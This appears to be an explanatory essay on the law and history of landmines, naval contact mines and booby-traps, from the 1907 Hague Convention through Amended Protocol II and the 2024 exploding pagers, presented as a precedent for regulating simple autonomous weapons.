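# Landmines, booby-traps and other victim-activated weapons as a precedent for governing simple autonomous weapons

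## What is a victim-activated weapon, and in what sense is it autonomous?

A victim-activated weapon is set off by the presence, proximity, contact or action of a person or vehicle, and nobody on the side that placed it chooses the moment it fires. Landmines, sea mines and booby-traps all work this way. States have negotiated rules for such weapons since 1907, when a conference at The Hague restricted contact mines at sea, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Those rules are newly relevant because armed forces now field weapons that use sensors and software to find and strike targets after a human has switched them on. Governments have debated how to regulate these autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and mines are the most similar weapons with a long legal record. How similar they are depends on how a mine works and on what "autonomous" means.

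### How a mine works

A mine has a sensor that responds to a physical quantity and an explosive charge that goes off when the sensor's reading passes a threshold. Many anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, respond to weight. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, uses illustrative thresholds of 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine.

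A tripwire fires the charge when someone pulls it. Influence triggers work without contact, by detecting the magnetic field of a ship or vehicle, or the vibration it sends through the ground. A booby-trap goes off when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe, such as opening a door. None of these triggers requires expensive hardware, and the simplest anti-personnel mines can cost as little as three dollars, according to *Anti-personnel landmines*, a chapter of nonproliferation-elearning.eu's online course on arms control.

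In a command-detonated weapon, a person replaces the sensor. A soldier watches the ground, decides whether to fire on whoever is there, and sets off the charge by cable or radio. Some devices can be set off either by command or by the victim. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025) explains that the American Claymore, though commonly called a mine, falls outside the legal definition of one when a soldier fires it by command. (Droege and Brehm are lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war.) According to the advocacy group Article 36, a person using a rifle or an artillery shell applies force to a "where and when", whereas a person using a mine specifies only a "what", and the place and time of the explosion depend on who turns up.

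That matters more the longer the weapon stays active. Once the soldier with the firing cable goes home, no one is left to decide to fire, but a buried mine can remain live for decades. Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, saw this as the central problem. She argued that laying a mine might be militarily justifiable on the day of the battle, but the mine will explode just as readily after the peace. Some mines limit the danger by self-destructing or self-deactivating, meaning that they blow themselves up or run out of something they need to work, such as battery power. Droege and Brehm respond that a short-lived mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is active, and that some will fail to self-destruct.

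### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds the users of every weapon, however simple. Three of its rules are particularly hard to follow with a weapon that fires later, at someone its user has never seen.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The rule also protects soldiers who have surrendered or who can no longer fight because they are wounded or sick.

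Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions supports the other two rules. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

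All of this depends on a judgement about particular people in a particular place. A gunner can make that judgement seconds before firing, but whoever lays a mine has to make it in advance, for everyone who might come along. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can assess it. On this view, the user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" starts, but the ICRC can point to the 1996 rules on mines, which attach several duties to laying them.

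The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to reconcile with the use of an ordinary mine. If a group of schoolchildren starts down a mined path, no one can suspend the attack unless they reach the children first. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

### Target profiles, and why a mine cannot discriminate

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes whenever its sensor data match a generalised "target profile", the pattern that the weapon treats as a target. The profile may be a weight, as in many landmines, or the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. In the ICRC explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Davison notes that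 the vehicle or the victim therefore triggers the strike, and the user does not know exactly who will trigger it, or where or when.

Whether a weapon meets this definition depends on which functions run without a human. A drone that only navigates by itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already picked, does not qualify. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC says explicitly that the technology may be rudimentary.

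A profile is always a stand-in for what the user wants to hit. The user of an anti-personnel mine wants to hit enemy soldiers, but the mine's profile is "more than 10 kilograms", which fits soldiers, farmers, cattle and all but the smallest children. Article 36 observes that the difference between what the user intends and what happens tends to grow with time, as a greater number and variety of things come into contact with the weapon.

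Suppose that of every 100 people who use a mined path, 20 are soldiers and 80 are civilians, and that they arrive in random order. Because any of them would set off the mine, the chance that the victim is a civilian is 80 per cent, the same as the civilian share of the traffic.

A weapon that could discriminate would fire more readily at soldiers. Let *s* and *c* be the numbers of soldiers and civilians in the traffic, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that a passing soldier and a passing civilian, respectively, set the weapon off. The probability that the first victim is a civilian is then

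*cq* / (*cq* + *sp*).

For the mine, *p* and *q* are both 1, so they do not affect the result. A trigger that fired at nine in ten soldiers but only one in ten civilians would greatly reduce the civilian share of victims on the same path, but that share would still be 8 / (8 + 18), or about 31 per cent.

The user of a mine can change only the traffic that passes over it. Fences and sentries may push the civilian share of that traffic close to zero, but it rises to 100 per cent once the army moves on and the villagers return, even though the mine itself has not changed. A higher trigger threshold helps only in part. Someone on foot will usually not set off an anti-vehicle mine, but Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) warned that such mines are prone to hitting both civilian and military vehicles, and that mines on and around roads caused the worst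 harm.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they are inherently unlawful, argues that the principle of distinction fundamentally concerns how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves. Minefields lend this some support, since a guarded minefield that no civilian can enter will kill no civilians. But the argument then depends on somebody controlling who walks there for as long as the mines work, and even a perfect fence would not protect a wounded soldier trying to crawl out and surrender. A separate rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Droege and Brehm report that some lawyers put anti-personnel mines in that class. The law therefore restricts some weapons themselves as well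 as their uses, but lawyers dispute whether it restricts mines in this way without a treaty that names them.

### Is a mine an autonomous weapon?

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) acknowledges in *What are LAWS?* that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but it lists anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among the weapons that already have autonomous functions. The ICRC and Davison both call mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because of how they work. A person arms the mine and leaves, a sensor detects something that fits the profile, and force follows with no further human decision. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a pressure plate or a computer triggers the weapon.

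Frank Sauer, a researcher at Bundeswehr University Munich who has followed the UN talks for ten years, disagrees. In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Sauer (2024) writes that a tripwire mine "exists in only two states: off or on". It does not select targets, so it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Sauer does find a crude autonomy in anti-tank mines that use sensors to pick out their targets. One example is the German PARM, a Cold War design that fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. A fibre-optic cable across the route registers pressure, so a car can cross it safely but a tank sets the mine off.

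Much of this disagreement is about what "select" means. A tripwire selects if the word means determining, without a human, which object receives the force, but not if it means sorting candidates by what they are. Sauer's distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the PARM's cable is also a threshold on a single quantity. A pressure plate that fires under a person but not under a rabbit sorts objects in the same way, only less well. Still, the narrow reading has an advantage, because a category that includes both a three-dollar mine and a warship's missile defences gives a treaty drafter very little guidance on how to treat either. Article 36 proposes agreeing first on the broad category, weapons in which machine analysis of sensor data leads to force, and only then dividing it up.

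Some governments want to separate "automatic" weapons, whose behaviour is more predictable, from "autonomous" ones. Germany went furthest, proposing a definition that covers only systems able to reason through a changing situation without pre-defined goals, and so excludes all mines. Article 36 does not use these two labels, though it accepts that differences in predictability matter.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in American forces, defines them much as the Red Cross does, as weapons that can pick and attack targets without further input from an operator once someone has switched them on. But it lists mines among the systems it does not cover. This exclusion is weak evidence that mines would otherwise meet the definition, because the same list includes systems that are not weapons at all. The directive may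 also change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reported in July that the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

Whether a mine is classed as autonomous makes no difference to the person who steps on it, or to the commander who ordered it laid, who must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions either way. The classification does affect who must approve a weapon. Under the Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must clear most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but mines are exempt from that review. The classification also affects how much a new treaty would cover. According to Article 36, some states are probably wary of a broad definition because it might include weapons they already own, while others fear that a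 definition limited to futuristic weapons would shield today's weapons from criticism.

The label matters most for precedent. If mines are autonomous weapons, states have already prohibited one class of autonomous weapons and restricted others, so such rules are possible. Human Rights Watch has used the history to make this argument. Docherty, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, reads both the 1907 sea-mine rules and the 1997 landmine ban as prohibitions on weapons that no human controls, and calls for the same treatment of autonomous weapons. Sauer rejects the parallel because he sees autonomy as a capability that almost any weapon could have. He argues that states therefore cannot ban it as they banned landmines, and should legally require meaningful human control instead.

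The functional reading better captures what mines and newer weapons have in common, which is that a person gives up the choice of who is harmed and when. But it explains poorly how these weapons go wrong, which requires a further distinction.

### Simple and sophisticated

A simple autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose trigger is a fixed threshold, a signal match or a basic image classifier, with no wider reasoning about the situation. This is a working label with no legal standing. Pressure mines and the PARM fit it. So does the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s. A cheap drone that dives at whatever its camera software classifies as a truck would also fit.

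The typical failure of such a weapon is easy to foresee. Anyone who knows that a mine fires at 10 kilograms knows that a 30-kilogram child will set it off. Engineers can also test for unusual cases, such as Sauer's example of a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre, which might press on the PARM's cable hard enough to fire it. But the weapon has no access to context. Readings of weight, heat or shape don't show that a soldier has surrendered or that a family has borrowed an army truck to flee.

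More capable systems can narrow that gap. Sauer imagines a successor to the PARM that fires only if an object weighs as much as a battle tank and also looks, sounds and gives off heat like a Russian T-72. Such a mine ought to hit fewer wrong targets than its predecessor, and a remote off-switch would let its owners intervene. But its image recognition would use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from example data. The results are probabilities, and small changes to the input can fool the software. An enemy might trick a mine that relied on vision alone into firing at a minivan. Article 36 adds that such software may mistake things for targets that look nothing like them to a person, so a commander cannot easily predict what else will trigger a strike. Davison calls this "unpredictability by design". The problem gets worse if the system keeps learning after launch, because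 the weapon that strikes then differs slightly from the one its owners tested.

The two kinds overlap. Even a basic image classifier is usually built with machine learning, so a drone that carries one can have both weaknesses: it takes no account of context, and its mistakes are hard to list in advance, whereas a pressure plate can be wrong about a person in only one way.

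## What happened when states first regulated self-triggering weapons, at sea in 1907?

A naval contact mine explodes when a ship's hull strikes it, whatever the ship's nationality. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the first in which navies used mines on a large scale, the two sides laid between 3,000 and 5,000 of them around Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria. The mines sank warships on both sides, but many broke loose and drifted into the shipping lanes of the Yellow Sea.

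The US Navy explained how moored mines came adrift in a memorandum attached to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906). The mooring chains corroded or chafed through, particularly in winter storms. If a chain parted close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. If it parted near the seabed, the weight of the trailing chain held the mine just below the surface, out of sight. In September 1905 an American squadron steamed past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The Navy listed 19 ships that drifting mines had destroyed off China, 12 of them from countries neutral in the war (China, Britain, Germany and the United States).

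Small boats fared worse. At the Second Hague Peace Conference, where 44 states met in 1907 to write rules of war, the Chinese delegation estimated that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people going about their peaceful work. *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences* (Higgins, 1909) reproduces the statement from the official record. Fishing boats, junks and sampans had sunk with everyone aboard, and two years after the peace China still had to equip coastal vessels to find and destroy floating mines.

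### Who wanted limits, and who resisted

Britain proposed the strictest draft. It would have banned unanchored contact mines, anchored mines that stayed live after breaking loose, and the use of mines for commercial blockade. It would also have confined minelaying to the belligerents' territorial waters or to within ten miles of a fortified naval port. Sir Ernest Satow, a British delegate, argued that neutrals' right to safe passage on the high seas should take priority over a belligerent's temporary right to fight there. The principle also suited Britain, which had the world's largest navy and merchant fleet. According to Higgins, the Royal Navy had already given up unanchored mines, and its anchored mines became harmless if they broke loose.

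Nobody objected to mines that an operator on shore fired through an electric cable. The conference left these command-detonated weapons out of the treaty because they posed no danger to peaceful shipping.

Weaker navies valued mines because they were cheap. Captain Castiglia, the Italian naval delegate, pointed out that a ship fleeing a stronger enemy might save itself by dropping mines in its wake. Italy and Japan therefore proposed to allow unanchored mines that quickly became harmless, and Britain accepted the change.

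Germany objected mainly to limits on where states could lay mines. Admiral Siegel argued that a country under blockade had to lay mines near the blockading squadron, which might be 20 miles or more offshore. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein added that rules sailors could not obey in an emergency would weaken respect for law, and that conscience and good sense were the surest guides. Higgins found the appeal to conscience unconvincing, since no state relies on conscience alone to prevent murder at home.

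In 1906 the US Navy Department called it "highly impolitic" to accept a complete ban on mines, because they were a cheap defence for a long coastline. But the government thought that no neutral should have to tolerate drifting mines, and its delegation proposed to prohibit unanchored mines outright. The American draft did not confine anchored mines to territorial waters.

Several stricter proposals won more votes for than against but failed because the committee kept only provisions that more than half of all delegations supported. One, which would have confined anchored mines to territorial waters, received 15 votes to 11, with 18 delegations abstaining or absent. Another, Colombia's proposal to allow anchored mines only for the defence of a state's own coast, received 16 votes to 15. Colombia's delegate, Triana, deplored the killing of brave men by a device that an absent enemy had left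 behind, which is close to a modern objection to autonomous weapons.

### What the convention required

The delegates signed Hague Convention VIII on 18 October 1907. In the preamble, they conceded that banning automatic contact mines was impossible for the time being, and set out to restrict them instead.

Under Article I, an unanchored contact mine must be built to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it, and an anchored one must be built to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, explains that the one-hour limit gives a warship time to escape its pursuer and protects everyone else afterwards. States later wrote comparable self-destruction rules for some landmines.

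The other provisions were looser:

- **Commerce.** Article II forbids contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". Higgins saw that a belligerent had only to claim some other object as well.
- **Precaution and notice.** States must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipowners, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines, and must tell a former enemy where it laid anchored mines off that enemy's coast.
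- **Grace period.** Under Article VI, states without compliant mines need only convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Britain proposed deadlines of one year for unanchored mines and three for anchored ones, and won 17 votes to 9, again too few.
- **Participation.** Under Article VII, the convention applies only between parties, and only if every belligerent is a party. A single outsider in a war therefore releases all the others.
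- **Duration.** The convention was to run for seven years and then continue for any state that did not denounce it. The parties promised to reopen the subject six months before the term ended, unless a third peace conference had settled it first.

The convention did not ban anchored mines on the high seas. Satow told the conference that Britain would not treat an act as lawful merely because the convention did not forbid it.

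### The First World War

Under Article VII, the convention applied only if every belligerent was a party. The Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the official Dutch list of parties, shows that Britain, Germany, France and Austria-Hungary had ratified by the end of 1910, but Russia never joined. Russia was already at war when British and German ships began fighting in August 1914, so the convention did not formally bind either navy. Germany and France had also exempted themselves from Article II when they ratified.

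Germany began laying mines at once. On 5 August the *Königin Luise* laid 180 mines off the English coast, and one of them sank the cruiser *Amphion*. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Minesweeping and Minelaying*, written shortly after the war, reports that the German fields of 1914 contained about 1,000 mines and sank 42 merchant ships. A field of 100 mines off Scarborough sank seven British steamers, seven neutral steamers and four minesweepers. Such fields endangered both warships and freighters, so even if Germany had accepted the rule, it would have been almost impossible to prove that commerce was their "sole object".

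The notice clause was useless against secret minelaying, because a captain whose safety depends on secrecy can always plead military exigency. The German raider *Wolf* laid mines off South Africa, India, Australia and New Zealand, and they sank some 15 ships. The Admiralty had no definite news of the *Wolf* until January 1918.

Mines still came adrift. Of the 200 that a German ship laid off northern Ireland in October 1914, 70 had washed ashore by the following April. In another case, villagers on Ireland's west coast mistook a stranded mine for a cask of liquor and tried to open it, and nine people died. Their deaths do not prove a breach of Article I, since a mine that no longer fires on contact may still explode when someone takes it apart. Even a plainly unsafe mine would have been weak evidence of wrongdoing, because Article VI set no deadline for states to finish converting their stock.

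Britain soon abandoned its own position. According to the historian Richard Dunley, in *Mines*, the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called mines "a hellish device", but by October 1914 he had ordered their use "on a Napoleonic scale". The British embassy in Washington gave the reasoning early in the war: if Britain held back while Germany mined the North Sea, Germany would go unpunished unless the neutral powers found a way to penalize it.

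According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, Germany laid more than 43,000 mines in the First World War, and 497 merchant ships were lost to them, or 586 by another count it notes. Britain laid 95,899 mines in the North Sea alone, according to marineforum, and British and American ships laid another 69,685 in a barrage between Orkney and Norway. That barrage crossed the high seas, where the British draft of 1907 would have banned mines.

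Losses eventually fell, but for practical reasons. The Encyclopedia Britannica lists 161 merchant ships lost to German mines in 1916, 170 in 1917 and 27 in 1918. It attributes the fall to better sweeping and intelligence, firmer control of shipping, a towed device that cut the mines' mooring wires, and German losses of ships and trained crews.

The convention's seven-year term ran out in January 1917, so talks on a replacement were due in July 1916, in the middle of the war. The third peace conference never met. The American admiral William Benson, in *Naval Mines* (January 1919), judged the convention "for the most part ineffective" because of its qualifying phrases, and noted that it did not appear to have hampered the states that had ratified it. Benson wanted to confine anchored mines to territorial waters and to require warnings before anyone laid them. The first idea was close to the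 British proposal of 1907, although Benson's own navy had just helped to mine the open North Sea.

### An early failure to control autonomous weapons?

Dunley describes contact mines as the first weapons to remove humans from military decision-making. Edwardian opinion was almost unanimously against them, but attempts to control them still failed, largely because mines were cheap and effective. Autonomous weapons also let their users deny responsibility, and every major navy prepared to use mines because it expected its rivals to do so. Dunley concludes that moral consensus is not enough to control autonomous weapons today. The disadvantages of using them must outweigh the benefits, and states need enough transparency to trust one another.

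The wartime record and the American correspondence of 1906 support most of this. In that correspondence, the State Department wrote that nobody could establish who was responsible for a particular drifting mine, so making belligerents pay for the damage would not solve the problem.

Dunley's account of the negotiations is less well supported. Dunley writes that Britain pushed for a ban on mines and that American opposition defeated the British proposals. In Higgins's record, the British draft restricts mines without banning them, and the American draft bans unanchored mines. The American delegation did reject much of the committee's text. But Germany led the resistance to limits on where mines could be laid, and even Germany was willing to forbid unanchored mines for five years. The motion to do so won 15 votes to 9, with Britain and the United States voting for it and Italy and Japan against.

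The conference also did not really decide whether a weapon should be unlawful because no human chooses its victim. Spain proposed to forbid contact mines until engineers could make them safe when adrift, but none of the other national drafts that Higgins records went that far. Most speakers worried about neutral ships. The conference still allowed indiscriminate anchored mines, provided that they stayed in place. The episode is therefore better evidence about how restrictions fail than about whether states would accept a ban.

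The restrictions also fared differently. The limits on purpose and the duty to warn required commanders to give up an advantage during a war, and left them to judge when they could do so. Engineers could meet the design rules in peacetime. The US Navy had said in 1906 that mines which became harmless when adrift "certainly can be made", and Benson kept both design rules in 1919 while calling the rest of the convention ineffective. Dunley is right about the war, since there is no good evidence that the design rules saved many lives between 1914 and 1918, but "failure" is too sweeping because navies still recognise them as a standard.

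### How the rules stand today

Hague Convention VIII is still the only treaty specifically on naval mines, and no state has withdrawn from it. Its wording is outdated because it refers to "automatic contact mines" and so does not cover the many later influence mines, which can detonate without touching a hull. Sweden later proposed a new agreement on naval mines but found little support.

Custom, meaning practice that states accept as law, may fill part of the gap. The Chatham House summary treats the convention as binding on all states through custom, but only for contact mines. Other mines fall under the general law of war, including the rule of distinction. The summary also says that a mine capable of discrimination need not become inactive if it breaks free, because its owners should program it to attack only lawful targets. This is a large exemption, and its safety depends on how well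 the mine's trigger can tell a warship from a freighter.

Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, doubts that the convention itself has become custom. Few states ratified it, and Article VII restricts it to those that did. The International Court of Justice, ruling in 1949 on mines in Albanian waters, based the duty to warn ships on general principles, not the convention. Plotnikov nevertheless argues that the principles behind the convention bind all states and extend to influence mines. The San Remo Manual, an influential expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, repeats most of the 1907 rules without the words "automatic" and "contact", and Plotnikov found no national military manual that excludes influence mines from these rules. By the same reasoning, a state that leaves armed sea drones waiting off an enemy coast should remove them when the war ends.

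Gaps in the 1907 convention's membership still matter. On 28 August 2026, *Centcom chief says Strait of Hormuz shipping lanes cleared of Iranian mines* (The National, 2026) reported that the United States had announced the strait's main routes were safe again. US forces had begun preparing to clear the mines on 11 April, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) noted Tehran's claim that only it knew where the mines were. Iran signed the convention in 1907 but never ratified it. Under Article VII, the convention therefore does not apply to the war, even though the United States is a party, and any Iranian duty to warn shipping or help remove the mines has to rest on customary law.

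## Why did technical limits on landmines and booby-traps fall short?

The first treaty rules specifically for landmines date from 1980, when states adopted Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty whose members decide by consensus. They revised it in May 1996 as Amended Protocol II. As at The Hague, the negotiators let armies keep the weapon but regulated its design and placement. The 1996 text also limits the share of mines that may fail to self-destruct. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

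### The 1980 rules

The original *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (ICRC, 1980) applies the rules of distinction and proportionality to laying mines. In towns and villages away from the fighting, soldiers may lay mines by hand only if the mines are close to an enemy military objective or the soldiers protect civilians with measures such as fences, sentries or warnings.

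The duty to keep records was narrow. Armies had to record "pre-planned" minefields and areas where they had made large-scale, pre-planned use of booby-traps. They only had to "endeavour" to record everything else. A unit that hurriedly laid mines as it retreated could probably leave no map without breaking any rule.

Mines delivered by aircraft, rocket or artillery are harder to map because nobody walks the ground where they land. The 1980 protocol allowed them only in areas that were or contained military objectives, and only if the user could record their location accurately or each mine had a mechanism to make it harmless once it no longer served its purpose. An army that could record the locations could therefore drop mines that stayed live indefinitely. For armies that used the mechanism instead, the protocol set no deadline for it to work and no standard of reliability.

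The protocol did not require mines to be detectable with a deminer's metal detector, and it did not cover civil wars. Jody Williams, the campaign coordinator, recalls in her foreword to a history published by UNODA (2019) that most mines in the early 1990s lay where the superpowers had fought proxy wars, and that they mainly killed and maimed civilians.

### What changed in 1996

The amended text, available as UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) from the UN Mine Action Service, is much longer and stricter.

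| | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil wars | Not covered | Covered, with duties for every side, including rebels |
| Records | Pre-planned minefields and large-scale booby-trapping; best efforts for the rest | All mines, booby-traps and other devices |
| Detectability | No standard | Anti-personnel mines must give a signal equal to 8 grams of iron |
| Anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance | A record or a neutralising mechanism | A record, self-destruction and back-up self-deactivation |
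| After the war | Parties try to agree on clearance | Whoever controls the area must clear the mines or keep them guarded and fenced |

The detectability rule addresses mines with so little metal that a detector misses them. An anti-personnel mine must now return a signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron in a single lump. Manufacturers have had to build this into new mines since January 1997, while armies could attach a piece of metal to older ones before laying them. The protocol also bans mines designed to explode when an ordinary detector passes over them. An anti-handling device, which explodes a mine when someone tampers with it, must not keep working after the mine has deactivated itself.

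The 8-gram standard for making mines detectable did not make existing minefields easier to clear. Verdragenbank's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, which lists the declarations states made on joining, shows that France, Israel and South Korea read the rule as not applying to mines already in the ground. The standard also does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can use mines that meet the self-destruction standard. It can also use mines that last for decades if it marks the perimeter, has soldiers monitor the area, keeps civilians out with a fence or other means, and clears the mines before it leaves. But the protocol excuses an army from these duties if it loses the ground to enemy action, which is when the guards are most likely to disappear. The force that takes over must then restore the protections "to the maximum extent feasible", although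 it may not know where the mines are. The protocol also lets troops use Claymore-type weapons, which throw fragments in one direction, without a fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and watch the area.

Several states interpreted these duties to suit their borders. Russia declared that a marked state border could count as part of a minefield's perimeter where armed intruders repeatedly tried to cross it. Parties must clear their mines and share their records at the "cessation of active hostilities", and South Korea declared that this point would come only when a peace regime replaced the 1953 armistice on the Korean peninsula.

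States could also postpone the most expensive changes. On joining, a government could declare that it would take up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force to bring old mines up to the detectability and self-destruction standards. China, Pakistan and Russia deferred both standards. Ukraine deferred the whole self-destruction standard, and Belarus deferred it only for hand-laid mines. The protocol entered into force in December 1998, so these deferrals ended by December 2007. In the meantime, the states had to minimise their use of non-compliant mines and meet part of the self-destruction standard. Hungary refused the deferral and promised to destroy its whole stockpile by the end of 2000.

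### What the reliability standard permits

The self-destruction standard covers all remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, and hand-laid ones outside guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose that an army drops 10,000 such mines and all of them arm. Up to 1,000 may still be lying intact on day 30, and up to 10 may still work on day 120. Let *f* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *g* the share of those failures in which the back-up fails too. The standard then requires

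*f* ≤ 0.1 and *fg* ≤ 0.001.

With *f* at its limit, *g* can be at most 0.01, so the back-up must disable at least 99 of every 100 mines that the first mechanism missed. The back-up can be less reliable if the first mechanism is more reliable. For example, if only 1 per cent of the mines failed to self-destruct, one in ten of those could stay live.

For someone who strays into the area on day 120, this is a great improvement, because 99.9 per cent of the mines no longer work. A deminer benefits much less. About 990 of the 1,000 intact mines no longer work, but they still contain explosive and look the same as the 10 that do, so the deminer has to treat all 1,000 as live. The standard therefore reduces the number of objects to find and remove by only 90 per cent, and a farmer cannot safely plough the field until someone has removed them all.

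The wording also fails to account for some mines and some days of danger. Mines that never arm, perhaps because the landing damaged them, do not count towards either percentage, but they remain on the ground. All 10,000 mines may be live for most of the first 30 days, and up to 1,000 may stay live until day 120.

These limits apply to the mine's design, and a mine designed to meet them can still perform worse in mud or snow. The protocol prescribes no test, gives no one a right to inspect, and does not require armies to count the mines that fail in the field. If self-destruction failed twice as often as the limit allows, the same 10,000 mines would leave 2,000 intact, of which 20 would be live if the back-up's failure rate stayed the same.

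Cluster munitions give some reason to expect disappointing results from self-destructing mines. They scatter small bomblets that should explode on landing, but Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, writes that so many fail to explode that they often act as landmines. Large numbers of munitions can therefore fail in use even when they are designed to leave nothing behind. Bomblets and self-destructing mines use different fuses, however, so the failure rate of one can't be used as the failure rate of the other.

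Most of these rules did not cover anti-vehicle mines. Remotely delivered ones need self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and hand-laid ones may stay live indefinitely. States discussed stricter rules for them in the CCW in 2006, and UNODA's record of the talks listed detectability and active life as the most controversial issues. The 1996 text had regulated both features for anti-personnel mines.

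### Booby-traps and "other devices"

Under the protocol, a booby-trap is any device "designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure" that goes off unexpectedly when someone performs an apparently safe act. It need not be explosive, as Sari notes in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps* (2024). The United States declared that a hand grenade rigged to a tripwire is a booby-trap and not a mine. Under that classification, the 8-gram rule and the self-destruction standard do not cover the grenade, because they apply only to anti-personnel mines.

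The protocol also has a category called "other devices" for hand-placed munitions, including improvised bombs, that are triggered manually, by remote control or after a delay. Many of these weapons are command-detonated, so a person chooses when they go off. The negotiators regulated them anyway, and in 1996 they extended the bans on booby-traps to cover these devices too.

Soldiers may never attach a booby-trap or other device to, or associate one with:

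- protective emblems such as the red cross, or medical facilities, equipment, supplies or transport
- sick, wounded or dead people, or graves and cremation sites
- toys and other portable objects made for children
- food or drink, or kitchen utensils outside military premises
- religious objects, or monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage
- animals or their carcasses.

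People touch most of these things because they are hungry, grieving, injured, caring for someone or very young. The rule bans the bait most likely to attract civilians rather than trying to improve the trigger, and a soldier can follow it without test equipment. Even so, the United States and Israel reserved the right to use "other devices", with precautions for civilians, to destroy food or drink that enemy forces would probably use.

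Article 7(2) separately bans devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". According to Britain's military manual, which Sari quotes, the ban is meant to prevent mass production of dangerous objects that civilians, especially children, might pick up. The 1980 version covered only objects that exploded when someone disturbed or approached them. The 1996 version dropped that condition and added "other devices", so a state can no longer avoid the ban by detonating the object by radio.

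### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, about 3,000 pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanon's health ministry counted more than 30 dead, including two children, and thousands injured. Observers widely attributed the attacks to Israel, which did not acknowledge them at the time.

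Israeli international law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany summarised the press reports in *Well, it Depends* (2024), published by West Point's Lieber Institute. According to those reports, Israeli intelligence set up a shell company in Hungary, which obtained a licence from a Taiwanese firm to make pagers. Hezbollah ordered 5,000 through an intermediary. The batteries contained small amounts of PETN, a hard-to-detect explosive. A coded message armed the charge, which then exploded either when the holder pressed two buttons to read the message or when a second signal arrived.

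If Israel was responsible, the 1996 protocol applied, because Israel had joined it in 2000 and Lebanon in 2017. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, noted in the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024) that Israel never accepted a 2001 amendment extending the rest of the CCW to conflicts between a state and an armed group. That doesn't matter here, because the protocol covers such conflicts by its own terms.

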